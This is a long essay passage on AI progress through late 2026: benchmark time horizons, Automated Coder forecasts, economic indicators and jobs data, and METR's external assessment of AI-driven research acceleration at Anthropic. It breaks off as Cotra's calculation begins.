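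The more cautious forecasts soon looked too slow. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half of the predicted 24 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's first forecast was too low, and the second will probably be too high. At Greenblatt's rate, horizons would not have reached 40 hours until about July 2027.

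In April the AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates earlier. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that growth was faster on METR's revised tasks and that new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer, though it rests on his judgement of what programming requires rather than on a measurement.

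| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1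 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which Lifland and colleagues thought was probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

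The third method used AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are not fully independent, because each requires someone to judge what level would correspond to automated programming. The forecasters also remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

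Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to include the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also graded *AI 2027* again and found that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it had predicted. At that pace, its takeoff would begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

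### Whether progress is still accelerating

Faster progress since 2024 could reflect a single jump to a higher speed or continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to distinguish the two by comparing eight kinds of curve. They range from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the equation for Good's argument does when returns are high enough. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test until the data ran out. Testing on later data matters because a complicated curve can fit past results closely and still predict poorly.

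Epoch AI applied the test to four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, so recent training may have helped less. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of speed harder to detect.

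Progress should follow two straight lines if developers had found a better way to train AI, and a curve that keeps getting steeper if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development. Epoch AI couldn't rule out the second explanation, because several steadily accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well as the two lines did. The three accelerating measures also consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies can easily train AI in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

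Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is useful because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100 percent, and scores near either extreme don't distinguish good models from better ones. Epoch AI's mathematics index, for example, treats a model's chance of answering a question correctly as dependent on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both. The mathematics index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI, but a point has no meaning outside the scale.

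In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 11 November newsletter reported a record 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take more than four months, but Fable 5.2 came out only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

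That is faster than the trend, but one record is weak evidence of acceleration, partly because the scores change after publication. Lee originally listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. The three-point change to GPT-6 Astra's score is more than half the new record's lead. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

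### Surges and rising tides

Even if the average improves smoothly, people in a particular job might see AI go from useless to excellent within months. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech looked for such surges in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They reasoned that surges should occur where AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, because a modest improvement then moves many tasks of similar length from almost certain failure to almost certain success. If the success rate falls gently, the same improvement raises it a little across all tasks.

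The study tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 written or partly written tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use it without edits. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study left out purely physical tasks.

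Starting from a 60 percent success rate, making a task ten times as long reduced success by only about 7 percentage points, whereas it would reduce success by about 41 points on GPT-5's curve from METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore found little sign of "crashing waves" and concluded that AI mostly advances like a "rising tide."

Their results also show why doubling times can mislead. They estimated that the length of task AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figures. But because their curve of success rate against task length is so flat, each doubling adds only about 2 percentage points to the success rate on any particular task, or 8 to 10 points a year. On METR's steeper curve for GPT-5, three doublings would raise success on a task from 50 percent to about 84 percent. METR's software tasks are much closer to a crashing wave, and also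 closer to the work of AI research.

AI's failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years at the rate Mertens and colleagues found. They projected that the leading models would complete 88 to 97 percent of the tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030, and considered this an upper bound because growth in computing power might slow. If AI research followed the same pattern, cutting failures from 30 percent to 3 percent would take seven to nine years. People would then have to do the last part of the work for a long time, and takeoff would be slow.

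There are reasons not to rely on that. The data end in the third quarter of 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding agents that followed it. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI could save at least 10 percent of the time, which removed some of the work AI was worst at. And their projection assumes AI won't speed up its own development, which is the point in dispute.

### Mathematics, and work that is harder to check

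Mathematics changed much faster than that. In July 2025, AI first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October, Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that AI's role in mathematics papers was growing, and by late November *Quanta Magazine* reported that about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI.

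A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can let AI attempt many proofs and train it on the attempts that succeed. Choosing which research question to pursue is harder to check, because it may not be clear for months whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree. METR added work of this kind to its tests on 20 November, along with much longer tasks. It described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, and experts have to judge the results of open-ended ones.

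One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation for AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

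Two days before METR's update, OpenAI, the company behind GPT-6 Astra, published data on its own staff's use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. Since they completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 percent horizon on this work is probably around two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

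Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from such data that the usual forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam used ECI scores to estimate that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That was 133 times the horizon Naam calculated for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

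The size of that gap depends partly on the 80 percent standard. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information available, and if more than a fifth of requests were like that, no agent could reach 80 percent. But impossible requests can't explain the whole gap, since the 50 percent horizons also differ widely. Naam's figure for METR's tasks is also an estimate from another index, not a direct measurement.

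Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart reported that AI could not yet do the staff's jobs. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two models at the top of the ECI and four others (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

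Real work includes much that benchmarks leave out, such as knowing a project's history, dealing with colleagues and noticing when a request makes no sense. If AI keeps improving more slowly at these things than at programming, the speed of AI research will still be limited by how fast people can do them, even as time horizons grow to months. But some of the gap may close quickly, because much of what a new employee lacks is information, and companies can give AI that information without waiting for a better model.

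## The economy up to late 2026: growth, jobs and adoption

If AI is transforming the world, economic statistics should eventually show it. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing the Takeoff Tracker (since renamed the Transformation Tracker), a set of twelve US economic series that should change if AI is starting to cause explosive growth.

### The Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) begins with the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 whether progress in computing would cross some boundary after which economic growth would keep getting faster. He concluded that such a boundary was not near.

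In economic theory, the need for workers limits growth today, because adding capital (machines, buildings and software) without adding workers raises output less and less. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the capital with the same number of workers raises output by 26 percent. If machines could do all the work, doubling the capital would double output. If such an economy produced goods worth half its capital each year, reinvested 30 percent of them, and lost 5 percent of its capital to wear, it would grow by 10 percent a year without any new inventions. Better technology would increase the output from each machine, which would raise the growth rate.

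Nordhaus proposed six signs of this change, and the lab uses three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology within capital. It left out two others because they are hard to measure regularly, and the last, a rising ratio of capital to output, because the theory doesn't clearly predict its direction. The ratio might rise while companies build up capital before automation pays off, but it should fall afterwards as each unit of capital produces more.

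The lab added several series of its own, the least familiar of which is the network-adjusted capital share. It traces a dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain to measure how much ultimately went to capital and how much to workers. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making more machines with no human labour. The series is directly relevant to the slower feedback loop through factories and robots that Cotra described.

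To classify each series, the lab fits a trend to data usually from 1997 to 2019, then simulates later values assuming the series stayed around its 2010 level. The lab counts the latest one-year average as mild evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of those simulations, strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th, and evidence against transformation if it is at or below the 20th. The readings of 1 July 2026 were as follows.

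| Indicator | Evidence | The lab's observation |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth (growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
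| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not decisively unusual |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
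| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long rise continues |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Long rise continues |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The only reading that had changed since the original version was interest rates, which the lab had first classed as neutral. Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, said there was still little sign of a rapid wave of automation.

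The two strong readings are less impressive than they look, because both series were rising long before ChatGPT. The lab compares each series with its 2010 level, so one that merely keeps rising at its old pace can reach the top category. The lab chose this method deliberately, since it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. Even if nothing had changed, two or three of twelve unrelated series would reach at least the mild category by chance. The neutral readings are more informative. Businesses own more computers and software than they did, but output and productivity are growing at ordinary rates, and workers are as necessary to the electronics supply chain as before.

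### Revenue, investment and computing power

AI companies' own figures, by contrast, show rapid growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. That was more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the whole first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). By November its annualised revenue was $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

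In the spring, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether this growth could last. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, was becoming a larger part of the total. Once Anthropic had most of the market, it might keep growing at the same pace or slow to OpenAI's. Later figures suggest a pace in between, with Anthropic's revenue growing at a rate of about sevenfold a year from the first half of 2026 to the third quarter. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth would slow.

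These sums are still small beside a world economy of more than $110 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue is less than 0.1 percent of that. But if it kept growing sevenfold a year, it would pass $25 trillion within three years, and at threefold growth it would reach about $2 trillion. So either AI revenue growth slows sharply before 2030 or the world economy changes greatly. The revenue figures can't show which will happen. Anthropic is betting on much more growth, as it has committed to spend about $895 billion, or about eleven years' revenue at the November rate, mostly on computing power.

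Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimated that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Much of the equipment is also imported. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that in quarters when imports rose sharply, they offset much of the boost to GDP.

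Computing capacity is growing faster than anything in the Takeoff Tracker. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or 2.5-fold growth a year. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but it expected that pace to slow. Demand has grown quickly enough to push up prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that higher prices for memory chips and software had raised the overall US inflation rate.

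### Output and productivity

The US economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year over the three years to mid-2026, while employment growth slowed almost to zero, according to Federal Reserve research cited in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). Output per worker, or productivity, therefore rose, and economists disagree about whether AI contributed.

In March 2026 Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised figures showed signs of gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues thought the improvement mostly had causes that predated generative AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggested that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Losing those workers raises the national average even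 if no individual worker becomes more productive.

If AI were behind the improvement in productivity, the industries that can use AI most, such as finance and information services, should be outpacing the others by a growing margin. Soto and colleagues found that productivity did grow faster in those industries, but the differences between industries had been fairly steady over time. That favours the sceptics, at least for the period up to early 2026.

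Workers complete particular tasks faster with AI. But a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster doesn't make the company 10 percent more productive if the code waits for someone to review it. GDP also leaves out some benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated that generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it.

### Jobs

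HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month. The job loss is close to no change in an economy of that size.

The clearest sign of a possible effect is among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) followed 25,000 firms through their payroll records and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations had grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it had fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and risen by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. By April 2026, the most exposed occupations employed about 12 percent fewer young workers than at ChatGPT's release, and the least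 exposed employed about 7 percent more. Employment was weaker where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but there was no clear pattern where they mostly work alongside it.

These workers made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the national figures. It is also unclear whether AI is the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern, but no link between that pattern and whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributed the drop in junior hiring to remote work, and a third found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.

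### How many firms use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share was about 18 percent at the end of 2025, according to Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Other surveys give much higher numbers. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, described in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 percent of businesses said they used AI. Part of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks and includes many small firms, which use AI less.

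Whichever figure is right, most of this use is light. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption among US firms was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives believed. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before.

The Census share rose by about 40% in a year, while Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold. Much of the new revenue must therefore have come from customers who already used AI and started using far more, or who switched from a competitor. An AI company can grow very large by selling to a small number of heavy users, well before the average business notices a difference.

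### Why impact might lag far behind capability

The economist Tyler Cowen had predicted something like this. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guessed that AI would raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. His reasons concern everything else that production requires, and he stressed that the guess did not come from pessimism about the technology.

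One is the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and people spend a larger share of their money on whatever hasn't improved, such as government services. Overall growth then depends more on the industries that improve slowly. For example, suppose people want software and schooling in equal amounts, and each initially employs half of the workforce. Productivity in software then doubles every year, while productivity in schooling stays the same. As workers move from software to schools, total output grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 11 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth. Total output can never exceed twice its initial level, however productive software becomes.

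Cowen also pointed to bottlenecks within a single industry. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve the drugs. Some work resembles basketball, where opponents keep shooting past the weakest defender. Cowen expected people to become the weakest members of teams that include AI, so the extra intelligence of each new model would be largely wasted. In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he added that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back.

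The history of electricity supports some delay. American manufacturers began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the change was not complete until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee. Cowen expected AI to spread faster than electricity. But US growth has stayed close to 2 percent in most years since the colonial period, despite enormous changes in technology. Without an explanation for that stability, Cowen distrusts any forecast far from 2 percent.

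An extra half a percentage point of annual growth makes less difference than Cowen suggests. After thirty years of growing at 2.5 percent a year, an economy would be only about 16 percent richer than if it had grown at 2 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call their view "AI as normal technology", likewise expect the weakest sector to limit growth. In *AGI is not a milestone* they note that an AI can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and they think society shouldn't. They also expect workers to keep moving to tasks that AI can't yet do as the automated ones become cheap, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

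A more recent version of the argument accepts that AI is advancing explosively. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, wrote in September that the explosion in capabilities was already happening, but that growth above 10 percent a year was still extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They were answering people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent. Standard growth theory allows it, they agreed, but only if all of the following hold:

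- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not on personal services or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas considered annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. A country growing at 4.7 percent becomes twice as rich in 15 years, while one growing at 16.6 percent becomes ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in 30 years. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

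All of these arguments depend on AI remaining unable to do some necessary part of production. In the example of software and schooling, growth fades only because schooling never improves. If AI also learned to teach, the limit would disappear. The historical cases are imperfect guides because an AI might help a factory owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do.

### Progress that economic data would miss

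AI could still improve enormously inside a few companies first. Cowen makes an exception for work that a machine can do without collaborating with people, and AI research could become such work. A company doesn't need customers or a regulator's approval to test a new training method on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can speed up without limit, partly because researchers crowd around popular ideas and miss better ones. But they think that if it did, some sudden effects could follow even if most industries adopted the results slowly.

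This would hardly show up in GDP. National statisticians generally value a company's in-house software and research at what they cost to produce. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times as productive with the same staff and chips, the recorded investment would stay about the same until the company sold something new. Kokotajlo's older objection to GDP, that people might lose control of AI before growth picked up, is especially strong here.

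AI capabilities have advanced much faster than economic statistics have changed. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues wrote that AI might be able to complete tasks lasting a full working week "within years". GPT-6 Astra could do so by November, but unemployment and growth had barely changed.

Both sides expect low growth at this stage, so more of it won't settle the argument, but other observations could. For example, if people limit how much AI can add to output, customers should gain less from each better model than from the one before. Anthropic's revenue is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since businesses have paid far more as the models improved. However, many of them are paying for programming, where an agent can do much of the work alone.

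Soto and colleagues list three signs that AI is spreading into the wider economy: a lasting change in employment among exposed workers, productivity gains that follow investment, and a widening productivity gap between exposed industries and the rest. If those signs grew stronger while AI kept improving at its usual rate, AI would look like a normal technology spreading faster than most. If AI progress accelerated sharply while the signs stayed weak, that would support the view that takeoff can begin inside laboratories. Checking this requires data on how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build it.

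Rising chip rents could also be a warning sign, because AI companies compete for chips even when they have nothing new to sell. Todd estimated that a leading chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If AI could replace office staff who earn $50 an hour, and chips remained scarce, buyers would bid the rent up towards the value of that work. Rents had been falling by about 30 percent a year, then rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Todd thought the increase might be only a temporary effect of popular coding agents. That explanation would be much less plausible if rents kept rising despite the rapid growth in chip supply.

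### The growth test

Most of these figures are American, but Christiano's test uses world output, which is growing about 3 percent a year. That is far below the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years, let alone the 100 percent needed to double it in one. If the whole world grew at Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent, neither doubling would have happened by 2040. As of December 2026, neither has happened, so the test is still undecided.

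## November 2026: how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most evidence about whether takeoff is starting inside AI laboratories has come from the laboratories themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, concluding that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was now causing most of the acceleration.

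### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

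Some of the most useful data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR knew when most employees had gained access to each one, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

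Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous data as well as its honesty.

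METR disclosed other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That gives METR a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, but it isn't obvious which way this would push the estimate, because a high figure makes Anthropic's technology look both impressive and dangerous.

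### The pace of progress

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had on average from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to scores from before October 2025 and another to scores since then.

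| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | about 2 |

A multiple of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because a benchmark index has no natural unit. When a model starts to solve the hardest tasks, its advance is large if those tasks are much harder than the ones just below them and small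 if they are only slightly harder. Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in many of its benchmarks, so fewer results can help show which assumption is right.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look bigger than it was and 1.4 more accurate. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own past the fairer comparison. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate any acceleration measured from it.

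Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. The newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. Epoch AI had been unable to tell from public data whether AI was still speeding up or had settled at a faster, steady pace. METR's data favour a lasting change of pace, but two growth rates fitted to two periods can't show whether the second rate is increasing.

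### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed that this was uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace of research has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

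Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

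METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This finding matters most for takeoff speed, because a doubled pace that soon levelled off would bring superintelligence only somewhat earlier. It is also among the hardest to check, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

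### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting this threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

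Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already met it.

That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but METR compared the present with an average over nineteen months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest earlier rate was 20 percent above METR's average, a pace of 2 on METR's scale is only about 1.7 on Anthropic's. It is also unclear whether AI must cause all of the doubling or only most of it. But the policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, so the company could meet the first condition before its models reach that pace.

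Anthropic's own estimates had been close to a factor of 2 since the summer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

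In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people find out in time to act, and outsiders did not learn how close Anthropic had come to the threshold in July until almost four months later.

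### Cotra's calculation

Cotra argued that if the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than twofold, perhaps tenfold. Her argument about this speedup, called the labour uplift, has three steps.

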